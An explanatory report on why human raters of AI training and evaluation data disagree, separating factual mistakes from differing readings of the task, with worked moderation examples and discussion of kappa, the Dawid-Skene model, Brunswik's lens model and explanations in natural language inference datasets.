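# When human overseers disagree about what the task is rather than the answer

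## What is the difference between disagreeing about the answer and disagreeing about the task?

AI developers rely on people to label training data, compare model outputs and check those outputs against written rules. An overseer is anyone whose judgments train, evaluate or check an AI system, and an overseer is called a rater when the job is to label or compare items. Raters often give different verdicts (final labels, scores or preferences) on the same item. One of them may have misjudged it. Sometimes, though, both understand the item but judge it by different standards, which means they are doing different tasks under the same instruction.

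Suppose a forum bans slurs, and two moderators review the same comment. Ruth keeps it and Omar removes it. They might disagree because the comment contains a slur in an unusual spelling that Ruth didn't recognise. Or the comment might quote somebody else's slur to object to it. In that case, both moderators see that the slur is a quotation, but Omar thinks the ban covers every appearance of the word, while Ruth thinks it covers only slurs that the writer uses against people. Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The distinction matters a good deal online because people who answer hateful posts often repeat part of them, as Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*.

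When Ruth fails to recognise the slur, the two have an answer disagreement. They share a reading of the rule, that is, one reasonable interpretation of it, which fixes what counts, how much it counts and how much is enough. They part only because Ruth lacked a piece of knowledge. When the slur is a quotation, they have a task disagreement, because they apply different readings. Pointing out the unusual spelling to Ruth settles the matter of the missed slur. Nothing in the comment can settle the matter of the quoted one, since the moderators already agree about everything in it, and somebody has to decide what the ban covers. (The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a parallel line between judges who dispute whether a case meets the agreed tests of law and judges who dispute the tests.)

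### A simple model of a judgment

A rater looks at an item and notices some of its features. The features that the rater takes to count for or against a verdict are the rater's criteria, and each has a weight relative to the others. The rater adds up the weighted criteria and compares the total with a threshold, the point at which the verdict changes. A lapse of attention or a wrong click can disturb the result. In symbols:

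total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + e

verdict = "remove" if total ≥ t, otherwise "keep"

Here xᵢ is what the rater perceives of criterion i (1 if present, 0 if absent), wᵢ is its weight, t is the threshold, and e is the rater's slip, which is zero if they make none. Moderators don't actually calculate this sum, but the model shows where two of them can differ. They disagree about the answer when they differ in x or e, and about the task when they differ in w or t. Ignoring a criterion is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

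For the comment that quotes a slur, the figures might look like this:

| | Both perceive | Ruth's weight | Omar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a slur | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Aims the slur at somebody | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Quotes the slur to condemn it | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |
| Threshold | | 2 | 2 |
| Verdict | | keep | remove |

Both moderators have the same facts and neither makes a mistake. They disagree only because they give quotation different weights. A different threshold can also change the verdict. A moderator with Ruth's weights but a threshold of 1 would remove the comment, as Omar does. A moderator who reads the task exactly as Ruth does, but whose screen cut off the part of the comment that condemned the slur, would reach a total of 3 and also remove it. Only this last moderator would change the verdict after seeing the full comment.

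Researchers sometimes deliberately vary the reading of the task while keeping the item fixed. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five annotators label each text separately under three stated criteria. Unplanned differences in threshold also occur. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which annotators judged one another's labels. The study found that some annotators were persistently stricter than others, and that certain pairs consistently aligned or diverged in their interpretations.

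A decision made without a key fact can look, from outside, much like one made under a harsh rule. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* describes a poem criticising Argentina's government that a user posted on Instagram in January 2025, spread over eight images. The second image contained two slurs. Automated systems at Meta, which owns Instagram, sent only that image to a moderator, who removed it without being able to see the other seven. A second reviewer upheld the removal. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the poem qualified for exceptions to the ban on slurs, and that a reviewer could hardly have known this from one image. It recommended that moderators see the whole post, which would correct x without changing w or t.

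*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to sort annotation problems by five sources. Two concern the answer: error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions, and impossibility, where the item holds too little information. Two mostly concern the task: ambiguity, where the instructions hold too little information, and subjectivity, where the verdict depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. The fifth, identity, concerns whether the right kind of annotator did the work. The distinction matters in practice because retraining an annotator may fix an error but won't fix an ambiguous instruction. The paper cites research on managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and not paying for it, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions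 or inadequate data.

### The four combinations

Verdicts can match or differ, and so can readings. That gives four cases:

| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same reading | Agreement | Answer disagreement |
| Different readings | Hidden task disagreement | Open task disagreement |

The bottom left cell is the troublesome one because verdicts alone don't reveal it. Suppose a user directs a slur at another user, without quoting anyone. Ruth's total is 3 + 2 = 5, Omar's is also 5, and both remove the comment. If the forum received only comments like this for a year, its records would show the two moderators agreeing every time. If a public figure then used a slur and hundreds of people quoted it in order to object, Ruth and Omar would disagree on every one of those comments, even though each was still judging comments the same way as before.

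Ruth's rule and Omar's rule fit the first year's verdicts equally well, so a model trained on those verdicts could follow either rule, or neither, when the quotations arrive.

Disagreement can also stay hidden when two differences cancel out. If Omar, with his broad reading of the ban, overlooks the slur in a comment that quotes one, he will keep the comment, and so will Ruth. Correcting his oversight would then make their decisions differ. Agreement in the top left cell doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may agree because they all misinterpret the concept in the same way.

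### How human judgments reach an AI system

The oldest route is labelling, in which raters assign each item to a category, such as hateful or not hateful, and a model learns to predict the category. Usually several people label each item and the developer keeps one "gold" label, which counts as correct. Often this is the majority vote, although some researchers reserve "gold" for experts' labels and call the majority's choice a "silver" label. Under a majority vote, the three imagined moderators who removed the quoted comment would outvote Ruth, and the label would not record their three separate reasons. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, criticise treating minority labels as noise, partly because the person in the minority may know more than the others about the item's context.

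Short instructions also leave a lot open when raters score text that a model has written. Reiter's *Human eval* collects examples from attempts to repeat earlier evaluations. One system, asked to define the scientific term "etchplain", produced "see etchplain". This is useless as a definition, but the raters disagreed about whether it was fluent. They had seen a few examples of fluency, none of them similar, and had no definition of it. In another study, raters had to count redundancies in restaurant descriptions. They could all see the repeated words, but it was unclear whether repeating a phrase like "low price range" made one redundancy, two or three.

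For chat models, developers often ask for comparisons. A rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r. The usual assumption is that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means near certainty. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as they can. The developers then train the chat model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If one rater prefers thoroughness and another brevity, both preferences go into the same r, since the basic formula has no term for who was judging or by what standard.

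Two kinds of document are meant to fix the standard in advance. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an output, often with points attached, such as two for a correct drug dose and one for advising the patient to see a doctor. A specification, which some developers call a constitution, contains a developer's rules or principles for how its model should behave. Human raters can apply either document, and so can a judge model, which is a language model that stands in for a human rater. In the terms used above, a rubric with points supplies the criteria and the weights, while a principle such as "be helpful without causing harm" supplies two criteria and leaves their weights to whoever applies it.

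### Measuring agreement

Annotation teams mostly check their work by inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same items the same labels. The plainest measure is the share of items on which two raters match. Its weakness is that two people who both say "keep" nearly all the time will match on most items even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

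κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, found by multiplying the two raters' rates of giving each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is below chance.

Suppose two moderators, Ruth and Omar, judge 100 comments. Forty aim a slur at somebody, and both moderators remove them. Fifty contain no slur, and both keep them. Ten quote a slur to condemn it, and Ruth keeps these while Omar removes them. Observed agreement is 0.90. Ruth removes 40 percent of the comments and Omar 50 percent, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Without the ten quotations, kappa would be 1, even though the moderators would still interpret the task just as differently. If the sample contained only quotations,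 kappa would be 0. Kappa would also be 0.8 if both moderators interpreted the task the same way and Omar had carelessly removed ten harmless comments.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators checked 120 conversations between an AI agent and an airline or retail customer. Both annotators had the company's policy, but they agreed only 65 percent of the time on whether the agent had complied with it. They then met to align their criteria and decided that the agent complied if the final state of affairs did, regardless of any missteps it had corrected along the way. Until then, a careful reader of the policy could have counted a corrected misstep as a violation or not. When the annotators judged again, they agreed on 74.2 percent of conversations, but kappa was only 0.306. On a separate question, whether the agent had been right to change the customer's records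 or leave them alone, they agreed on 75.0 percent, and kappa was 0.477.

The two match rates are almost equal, so the gap in kappa must come from pₑ. Solving the formula for pₑ gives about 0.63 for compliance and 0.52 for the records question. Im explains that both annotators answered "compliant" more often after the meeting, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The study is small, and Im was one of the two annotators. Still, the meeting had removed at least one difference in interpretation, and plenty of disagreement remained. The figures do not separate the remaining disagreement about the answer from disagreement about the task.

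### Disagreement among the people who build the tests

A similar distinction appears among researchers who design benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. A benchmark consists of a task in a fixed format, a set of inputs with correct outputs, and a scoring method. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why researchers may think a benchmark is poor. They may conceive of the task differently from the benchmark's creators, which is a conceptualisation disagreement. Or they may share the creators' conception but think that the format, data or scoring measures it badly, which is an operationalisation disagreement.

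People's conceptions of a task can differ over the abilities it involves, what counts as doing it correctly (including which methods are legitimate), and contested ideas built into it, such as "understanding". For example, the researchers who built one benchmark for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, thought the task should span many genres of text and faulted an earlier benchmark for drawing on only one. In machine translation, the disagreement is more often about operationalisation, or how to measure performance on the task. Many researchers agree that an automatic score should track human judgments of quality but complain that the popular scores do so weakly.

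Subramonian and colleagues also surveyed 46 practitioners, most of them academic researchers, on how clearly and consistently their field defines eight language tasks. Average scores on a scale from 1 to 6 ranged from 3.93 for natural language inference to 5.26 for machine translation. Individual scores for natural language inference and sentiment analysis ran from 2 to 6, so respondents disagreed about how well defined those tasks were. Machine translation scored highest for clarity, but its scoring methods got poor marks, which suggests that unclear task definitions and poor scoring methods are separate complaints. However, the survey measured impressions and did not collect and compare respondents' own definitions, which would have been direct evidence of whether they understood the tasks differently.

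Conceptualisation disagreement is the same thing as task disagreement. Operationalisation disagreement differs slightly from answer disagreement, because two researchers can know all the same facts and agree on what makes a translation good, but still disagree about whether a given score measures it.

### Where the line blurs

The model treats each x as a plain fact, which is too simple for many criteria. Meta's current *Hateful Conduct* policy, for example, allows people to quote slurs in order to condemn or report them, and to use them about themselves or in an empowering way, "where the speaker's intention is clear". Two moderators who disagree about whether a particular writer's intention was clear will sound as if they are disagreeing about a fact. They may be, if one of them missed the caption. But one may want an explicit statement of intent where the other is satisfied by context,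 in which case they have different thresholds for "clear". You can find out which it is by asking each of them what would have been enough.

The word "derogatory" raises the same problem. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that target their own communities. Whether a post used the slur in a derogatory way was one of the features most closely tied to whether an annotator would report it. Yet agreement was low on every question, including those about features. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 across the three slurs. Annotators who differ over "derogatory" may have read a post's tone differently, or they may have different ideas of what makes a slur derogatory, and they had no training that might have given them a shared definition.

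Subramonian and colleagues concede that the line between their two categories is often blurry, since nobody can be certain that everyone in a group conceives of a task in the same way. If a benchmark fails to show whether models can handle "real-world" text, the phrase may be too open-ended, or everyone may know what it means but the data may be hard to get. Even so, some disagreements come from mistakes about the answer, not from each rater following a private rule for the task. Some verdicts are unacceptable on any reasonable reading of the task, and a rater who says "I missed that" and changes the label has given good evidence of a mistake.

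Some differences fit neither description well. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reviewed their own mismatches. They had given exactly the same answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside mismatches where they accepted the other answers as equally and simultaneously correct, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question. In most of the remaining cases, an annotator had understood the comment differently but accepted that the other understanding was also valid. In the model, that difference has to go in x, even though nobody has made a mistake. Fleisig and colleagues also describe reasonable people who fully understand the purpose of a labelling job and still hold different opinions. Their weights differ, so this belongs with task disagreement, but a clearer instruction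 would not remove it unless it specified whose weights to use.

The evidence needed to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is often missing. In 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted a series of images showing Arabic slurs, with a caption saying that the aim was to reclaim them. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post in turn: one took no action, one removed it, one restored it, one removed it again and one upheld that removal. The moderator who took no action was handling a complaint about nudity or sexual activity, and so may not have been considering slurs. The Board held that the post plainly fell within the exceptions to the ban on slurs and called the removal a clear error. When it asked why three moderators had decided otherwise, Meta declined to speculate, because its reviewers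 do not document their reasons. They may have overlooked the caption, or they may have read it and thought that the exceptions did not cover the post.

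## Can the two kinds of disagreement be told apart from the labels alone?

The two kinds of disagreement usually can't be told apart from the labels alone. Careless raters who share a reading of the task can produce the same labels as careful raters who don't, and then no calculation on the labels can separate the two cases. The best-known statistical model for labels from several raters assumes that every item has one true label and counts any departure from it as an error. A method from the psychology of judgment distinguishes different standards from inconsistent use of one standard, but it requires a record of each item's features as well as the labels.

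### One true label and an error table per rater

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the right entries. In one example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, according to Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988).

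In the model, every item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each label has a prevalence, the share of items for which it is true. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability that the rater will choose each label when the true label is "remove" and when it is "keep". If you knew the error tables, you could work out the likely true labels, and if you knew the true labels, you could fill in the error tables. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated:

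1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count each rater's mistakes to fill in the error tables, and count the labels to get their prevalence.
3. Use the tables and prevalences to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes's rule:

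P(true label is k) ∝ prevalence of k × the product, over all raters, of P(rater's label if the truth is k)

The model can overrule a majority of raters. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two raters choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. Label 1 is true of only 20 percent of items, and the two raters who chose it often choose it wrongly. Multiplying each label's frequency by the probabilities of the three raters' choices, if that label is true, gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for label 2. Label 1 therefore has a probability of 0.11. When they applied the model to crowdworkers' judgments about the meanings of words in sentences, it gave high confidence to most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The model is very useful for that sort of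 task, where most disagreement may well be error.

### How a different reading becomes an error rate

Return to the forum that bans slurs. Ruth thinks the ban exempts quotations, Omar thinks it doesn't, and a third moderator, Lena, reads it as Omar does. They judge 100 comments without a single slip:

| Comment | Number | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims a slur at somebody | 40 | remove | remove | remove |
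| Contains no slur | 50 | keep | keep | keep |
| Quotes a slur to condemn it | 10 | keep | remove | remove |

The majority vote makes "remove" the true label for 50 comments. Ruth removed 40 of those, so her error table shows her missing 20 percent of violations, while Omar and Lena appear to make no mistakes. Ruth is therefore rated the weakest of the three, even though she applied her reading perfectly. For each quotation, step 3 then gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 for "remove" and 0.5 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 for "keep". This makes "remove" certain, and further rounds change nothing.

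The model favours Omar and Lena because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently, given the true label. If Ruth's labels were the true ones, Omar and Lena would each have wrongly removed 10 of 60 comments. Independent mistakes at that rate would coincide on fewer than two comments on average (60 × 1/6 × 1/6), but Omar and Lena removed the same ten. They did so because they interpret the task the same way, an explanation that the model's assumption rules out.

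Suppose instead that Ruth agrees with Omar about the ban, but is tired and overlooks ten of the 50 slurs. The three columns of verdicts could be the same as before. Any method that takes only those columns as input must give the same output in both cases.

Walter and Irwig encountered this problem in real data. Three experienced readers had examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model's estimates of the false-positive rate were 3.5 percent for the second reader and about 1 percent for each of the others. Its estimates of the rate of missed cases were 36 percent for the second reader and 24 and 25 percent for the others, but these were imprecise, so that gap could be chance. Walter and Irwig concluded that the second reader was either less accurate or using a different diagnostic strategy, despite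 attempts to standardise what counted as abnormal. They noted that the other two readers' errors might also have been correlated.

More raters help up to a point. With two possible labels and three raters, the model has seven quantities to estimate and the data supply seven independent counts, so none are left over to test the model's assumptions. With a fourth rater, there are nine quantities and fifteen counts, so the assumptions can be tested. Suppose a fourth moderator, Karl, reads the ban as Ruth does. If "remove" is the true label for the quotations, Ruth and Karl each miss 10 of 50 violations. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect about 2 comments that both missed and about 16 that only one of them missed. Instead, they miss the same ten, which a check of the model's fit would detect. But the same pattern would appear if Ruth and Karl shared Omar's reading and neither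 had ever learned a coded spelling used in ten of the comments. The labels can therefore show that there are two camps, but not whether they disagree because they read the ban differently or because one camp doesn't know the spelling.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated the harm to minority views with 150 annotators, 500 items and five labels per item. About a fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority group that disagreed with the majority on some items, and annotators in both groups sometimes answered at random. Dawid and Skene's model, majority voting and three related methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but did worse on the minority's as the share of contested items grew. The researchers' own model, which infers a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' true labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81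 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes a single truth. The researchers warn that people who rely on the older models may mistake good annotators for bad ones.

Their method needs to know which group each person belongs to, which the labels don't show, and it assumes that everyone in a group has the same correct answer. Demographic groups are an unreliable guide to how people read a task. Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in their survey, *Beyond Consensus*, that demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters annotators by how much they agree with one another. That avoids guessing from demographics, but moderators who had never learned a coded spelling would also form a cluster, so a cluster could reflect a shared gap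 in knowledge rather than a shared reading of the task.

Another option is to stop assuming that each comment has one correct label. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model to predict each annotator's labels separately. On seven tasks in hate speech and emotion detection, it matched or beat a model trained on majority labels. This approach preserves Ruth's pattern even when most annotators disagree with her. But even if the model correctly predicts that Ruth will keep a comment, the prediction doesn't show whether she excuses the slur or fails to recognise it.

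### The lens model

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, using a framework associated with Egon Brunswik. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that people often use imperfect cues to judge something they cannot observe, as a forecaster uses today's temperature and rainfall to judge tomorrow's weather. The cues, which correspond to what this report calls criteria, are like a lens between the person and the object. If researchers record the cues and a person's judgments in a series of cases, they can use regression to estimate how much weight the person gives each cue.

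For two judges of the same cases, Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, use the lens model equation:

r = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

- r is the correlation between the two judges' actual judgments.
- R₁ is the correlation between the first judge's actual judgments and those predicted from that judge's estimated weights. R₂ is the same for the second judge. An R of 1 means that the estimated weights account for every judgment.
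- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and so measures how similar the judges' standards are.
- C is the correlation between what the predictions leave unexplained in each judge's judgments.

Suppose two pairs of raters score answers for quality, and accuracy and clarity vary independently across the answers. In the first pair, the raters share one set of weights for accuracy and clarity but apply it inconsistently. In the second pair, the raters are perfectly consistent, but one looks only at accuracy while the other gives accuracy a weight of 0.64 and clarity a weight of 0.77.

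| Pair | G | R₁ | R₂ | C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, applied inconsistently | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Different weights, applied consistently | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | not needed | 0.64 |

For the first pair, r = 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For the second, r = 0.64 × 1 × 1 = 0.64, and C drops out because it is multiplied by zero. Anyone who saw only the scores would find the same agreement in both pairs. Shorter sessions might help the first pair but wouldn't help the second, who need someone to decide whether clarity matters.

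The equation separates the two pairs only because the researcher knows the cues and has modelled them correctly. Suppose a third pair apply their weights with perfect consistency. Both give accuracy a weight of 0.8, but one gives 0.6 to humour and the other gives 0.6 to politeness. If the researcher records only accuracy, and the three qualities are unrelated, the result is G = 1, R₁ = R₂ = 0.8 and C = 0. The inconsistent pair has the same figures, but this pair disagrees about the task. If both had valued humour, C would have been 1 and r would have been 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. A positive C can therefore be a sign of a missing cue, but Dhami and Olsson caution that C is difficult to interpret.

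A low R can also come from a rule that the regression cannot represent. A rater who marks down both short and long answers may be completely consistent and still look erratic in a model where scores can only rise or fall steadily with length. The rule "Remove slurs unless the writer quotes them" causes a similar problem because the effect of one cue depends on another. Kaufmann and colleagues note that when cues combine in such ways, assessing the importance of each one may be difficult or even impossible.

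The equation also can't detect differences in overall strictness, because correlation ignores them. A rater who scores every answer two points lower than a colleague can still have G = 1 and r = 1 with that colleague. If a score of 7 means "publish", the stricter rater will reject some answers that the colleague would publish. An analyst therefore also has to compare their average scores.

### Why disagreement can outlast a shared standard

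Kenneth Hammond, who adapted the lens model to disputes between people, wanted to know whether differences in thinking alone could cause conflict, without rival interests. In his standard experiment of the 1960s, researchers first trained two people separately to rely on different cues. They brought the two together to judge new cases, without telling them that their training had differed. For each case, both people made a judgment and shared it with the other. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then each privately reconsidered. Where a correct answer existed, the researchers then revealed it.

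Berndt Brehmer reviewed this research in 1976. According to Dhami and Olsson's summary of the main findings, people's standards converged but their disagreement fell very little. As the weights grew more alike, each person applied them less consistently. People abandoned their old standard faster than they learned to use the new one. In the equation, G rose and R fell. In an invented example with C at zero, two people who begin with G = 0.5 and R = 0.95 each have r = 0.45. If G rises to 0.9 and R drops to 0.7 for each, r is 0.44. Nobody could tell from how often their answers match that they now agree about the task.

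Agreement also depended on the cases. When cues tended to occur together, people agreed more even though their standards had moved less. If accurate answers are nearly always clear, a rater who cares only about accuracy and a rater who cares only about clarity will give much the same scores. When the cues predicted the right answer poorly, agreement fell because people judged less consistently, not because they weighted the cues more differently.

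These results matter for the calibration meetings that annotation teams hold to align their standards. Disagreement just after a meeting may mean that the meeting failed, or that the raters accepted a new standard but aren't yet used to it. The second possibility might explain some of the disagreement that remained between Im's two annotators after they aligned their criteria, though Im's figures can't confirm it. In later studies, feedback on how people weigh cues made groups more consistent without making them agree more, while sharing the feedback within a group increased agreement without improving accuracy.

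This research is limited because most of the classic experiments used pairs of people who had learned their standards in the laboratory, although Brehmer reported that many of the findings also appeared with real tasks. Research of this kind then nearly stopped. Dhami and Olsson found only 17 relevant studies among the 126 publications after 1976 that cited Hammond's or Brehmer's central articles, and few researchers had directly studied why people apply their own standards inconsistently.

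### A model with four components

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* combines ideas from both traditions. Its model divides the variation in labels into four components:

- **Item difficulty** (β): some items are ambiguous or hard for everybody.
- **Rater tendency** (ρ): a rater may lack expertise, lean towards one label or be unusually strict across many items.
- **Situational noise** (σ): the same rater may answer differently when tired or distracted.
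- **Interpretive variation** (δ): raters may hold stable but different beliefs about the correct label for an item.

The traditional version of the model has a single truth, μⱼ, for item j. The extended version gives each rater i a personal truth, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, and the observed label depends on that personal truth and the other three components. In this report's terms, σ represents slips, and δ mostly reflects differences in weights or thresholds. Rater tendency could reflect either kind of disagreement, since it covers both ignorance and strictness.

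Two invented examples in the paper show why even repeated labels may not be enough to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Two raters each judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. The first calls it offensive both times and the second calls it inoffensive both times, because they have different thresholds. They label "Whatever you say, boss" the same way, but here both believe that sarcasm is offensive and the second rater keeps missing it. The difference appears only when the raters review their labels. The second rater would stand by the labels for the first remark, but would change those for the second if they noticed the sarcasm during the review.

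The researchers applied the model to a set of 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Four annotators had labelled the pairs and written explanations. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose they were. The diagnostic test models the chance that one annotator, acting as judge, will accept another's answer:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller effect + judge effect + item effect + labeller–judge pair effect

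If the items account for most of the variation, the annotators are probably all aiming at one shared truth and finding some items hard. Large differences between labellers and between particular pairs would suggest personal truths. The estimates were:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

The paper concludes that personal truths describe this task better than a single truth does. Its figures only partly support this. In the paper's ideal profile for personal truths, labeller and pair variance far exceed item variance. But item variance is actually about four times pair variance, and labellers hardly differ. The largest component of variance comes from differences in how strictly the judges accepted answers. A strict judge may have a higher threshold for what makes sense, which would be a task disagreement,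 or may have followed the explanations less well. The estimate of this component is also rough, because there were only four judges.

A separate analysis further supports the conclusion. It counted answers as errors only when annotators later rejected their own answers. These rejections varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. On ambiguous items, the odds of disagreeing with the consensus label were about nine times higher, but the odds of annotators rejecting their own earlier answers were about a third lower. So annotators were, if anything, more inclined to stand by their answers on the items that divided them. However, the rejections are not fully independent of the ambiguity classification, because both rely on judgments from the second round. The researchers classed an item as ambiguous when annotators had accepted more than one label for it in that round.

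The data cannot properly measure situational noise either, because no annotator labelled the same item twice. The two "trials" in the analysis are one original label scored with and without the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that two annotators may align because they had the same training, use the same shortcut or have similar expertise. They describe the diagnostic as evidence for different interpretations, not as proof.

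### What other data would separate them

The simplest addition is to have raters score some items twice. If the raters in the inconsistent lens-model pair did this, and their slips were random, each rater's two sets of scores would correlate at R², or 0.64, the same as the correlation between the two raters. Each rater in the consistent pair would have a correlation of 1 with their own earlier scores. So would the raters who valued humour and politeness, even if the researcher had never thought to record either. Inconsistency is common enough to be worth measuring: Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If two raters differ no more often than each differs from their own earlier answers, slips alone could explain the disagreement. The repeats need to be far enough apart that raters don't just remember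 their earlier answers. Repeats also can't show whether a consistent rater reads the task differently or lacks some relevant knowledge.

Known features help with that gap, especially if researchers vary them one at a time. Moderators could judge two comments that contain the same slur, spelled the same way, where one aims it at somebody and the other quotes it to object. If Ruth removes the first and keeps the second, she recognises the slur and treats quotation as an exemption. A sample of ordinary comments might never separate the two features, because nearly every slur in it could be an attack.

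Raters can also answer questions about individual criteria before giving a verdict, such as whether a comment contains a slur and whether it quotes one. Together with repeats, those answers would distinguish three explanations for the ten comments that Ruth kept:

| Why Ruth kept them | Verdict on a second look | "Does it contain a slur?" |
|---|---|---|
| She was tired and overlooked the slurs | mostly "remove" | yes |
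| She doesn't know the coded spelling | "keep" | no |
| She thinks the ban exempts quotations | "keep" | yes |

Asking Ruth whether a comment contains a slur may make her read it more closely than she normally would, so it would be sensible to collect her ordinary verdicts first. A question that contains a word like "derogatory" can also reintroduce the dispute about the task. Asking raters for their reasons may reveal this.

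Even good questions are of limited use if raters rarely judge the same items. In the hate speech data that Davani and colleagues used, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts, but only about three of them labelled each post. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* recommends that several raters judge the same items, with some items judged more than once by the same rater, and that developers record who the raters are. A developer could do this for a small sample, chosen to include the features most likely to divide raters, and label the rest as usual.

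## What do raters' own reasons reveal?

Raters' explanations of their labels often show that they were answering different questions, sometimes even when they chose the same label. Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a rater reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). If the premise is that a man is lying on a bench with his eyes closed, the hypothesis that he is standing is a contradiction. The hypothesis that he is asleep is harder to label, because the rater has to decide whether "very likely" is good enough for "true".

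NLI suits this research because the items are short, there are only three labels, and raters still disagree a lot. For e-SNLI, an early dataset, researchers collected explanations for labels that other people had already chosen, so the explanations show how someone could defend a label, but not why anyone picked it. In the newer datasets, the person who chooses the label also explains it.

### One sentence pair, four reasons

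For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked 48 native English speakers to label 122 items and explain their labels. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations, from at least ten people per item. Earlier annotators had disagreed about 110 of the 122 items, so the results don't show how common such disagreements are in ordinary data.

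One premise reports that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has "a very large pundit following" because of this view. Four of the responses were:

| Rater | Label | Reason | Main question the rater answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | "Most pundits" could mean a very large following | Is the following very large? |
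| 2 | neutral | Most pundits might be two out of three, and they might follow him for other reasons | Is the following very large? |
| 3 | neutral | He may have a following, but perhaps not because of this view | Is this view the cause? |
| 4 | false | He may have a large following, but one event wouldn't create it overnight | Is this view the cause? |

Raters 1 and 3 chose different labels, but their reasons don't contradict each other. Rater 1 considers the size of the following and doesn't mention its cause. Rater 3 is willing to grant that Stephanopoulos has a following and objects only that it may have another cause. They seem to use different criteria. If the premise had added that pundits followed him because of his television programme, Rater 1's reason would still support "true", while Rater 3's would now support "false".

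Raters 1 and 2 seem to have considered the same question but required different amounts of evidence. The instructions were to judge whether the hypothesis was most likely to be true, and Rater 1 applied that standard. Rater 2 applied a stricter one, objecting that "you cannot infer" a large number from a majority.

These readings are inferences from a sentence or two. Rater 1 may have thought about the cause and found it too obvious to mention. To find out, you could ask Rater 1 whether the hypothesis would still be true if the pundits followed Stephanopoulos for some other reason.

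Jiang and colleagues found raters answering different questions in this way on 28 of the 122 items. They found clear misreadings in only six responses, across three items, although raters' explanations won't reveal every misreading.

### Matching labels with different reasons

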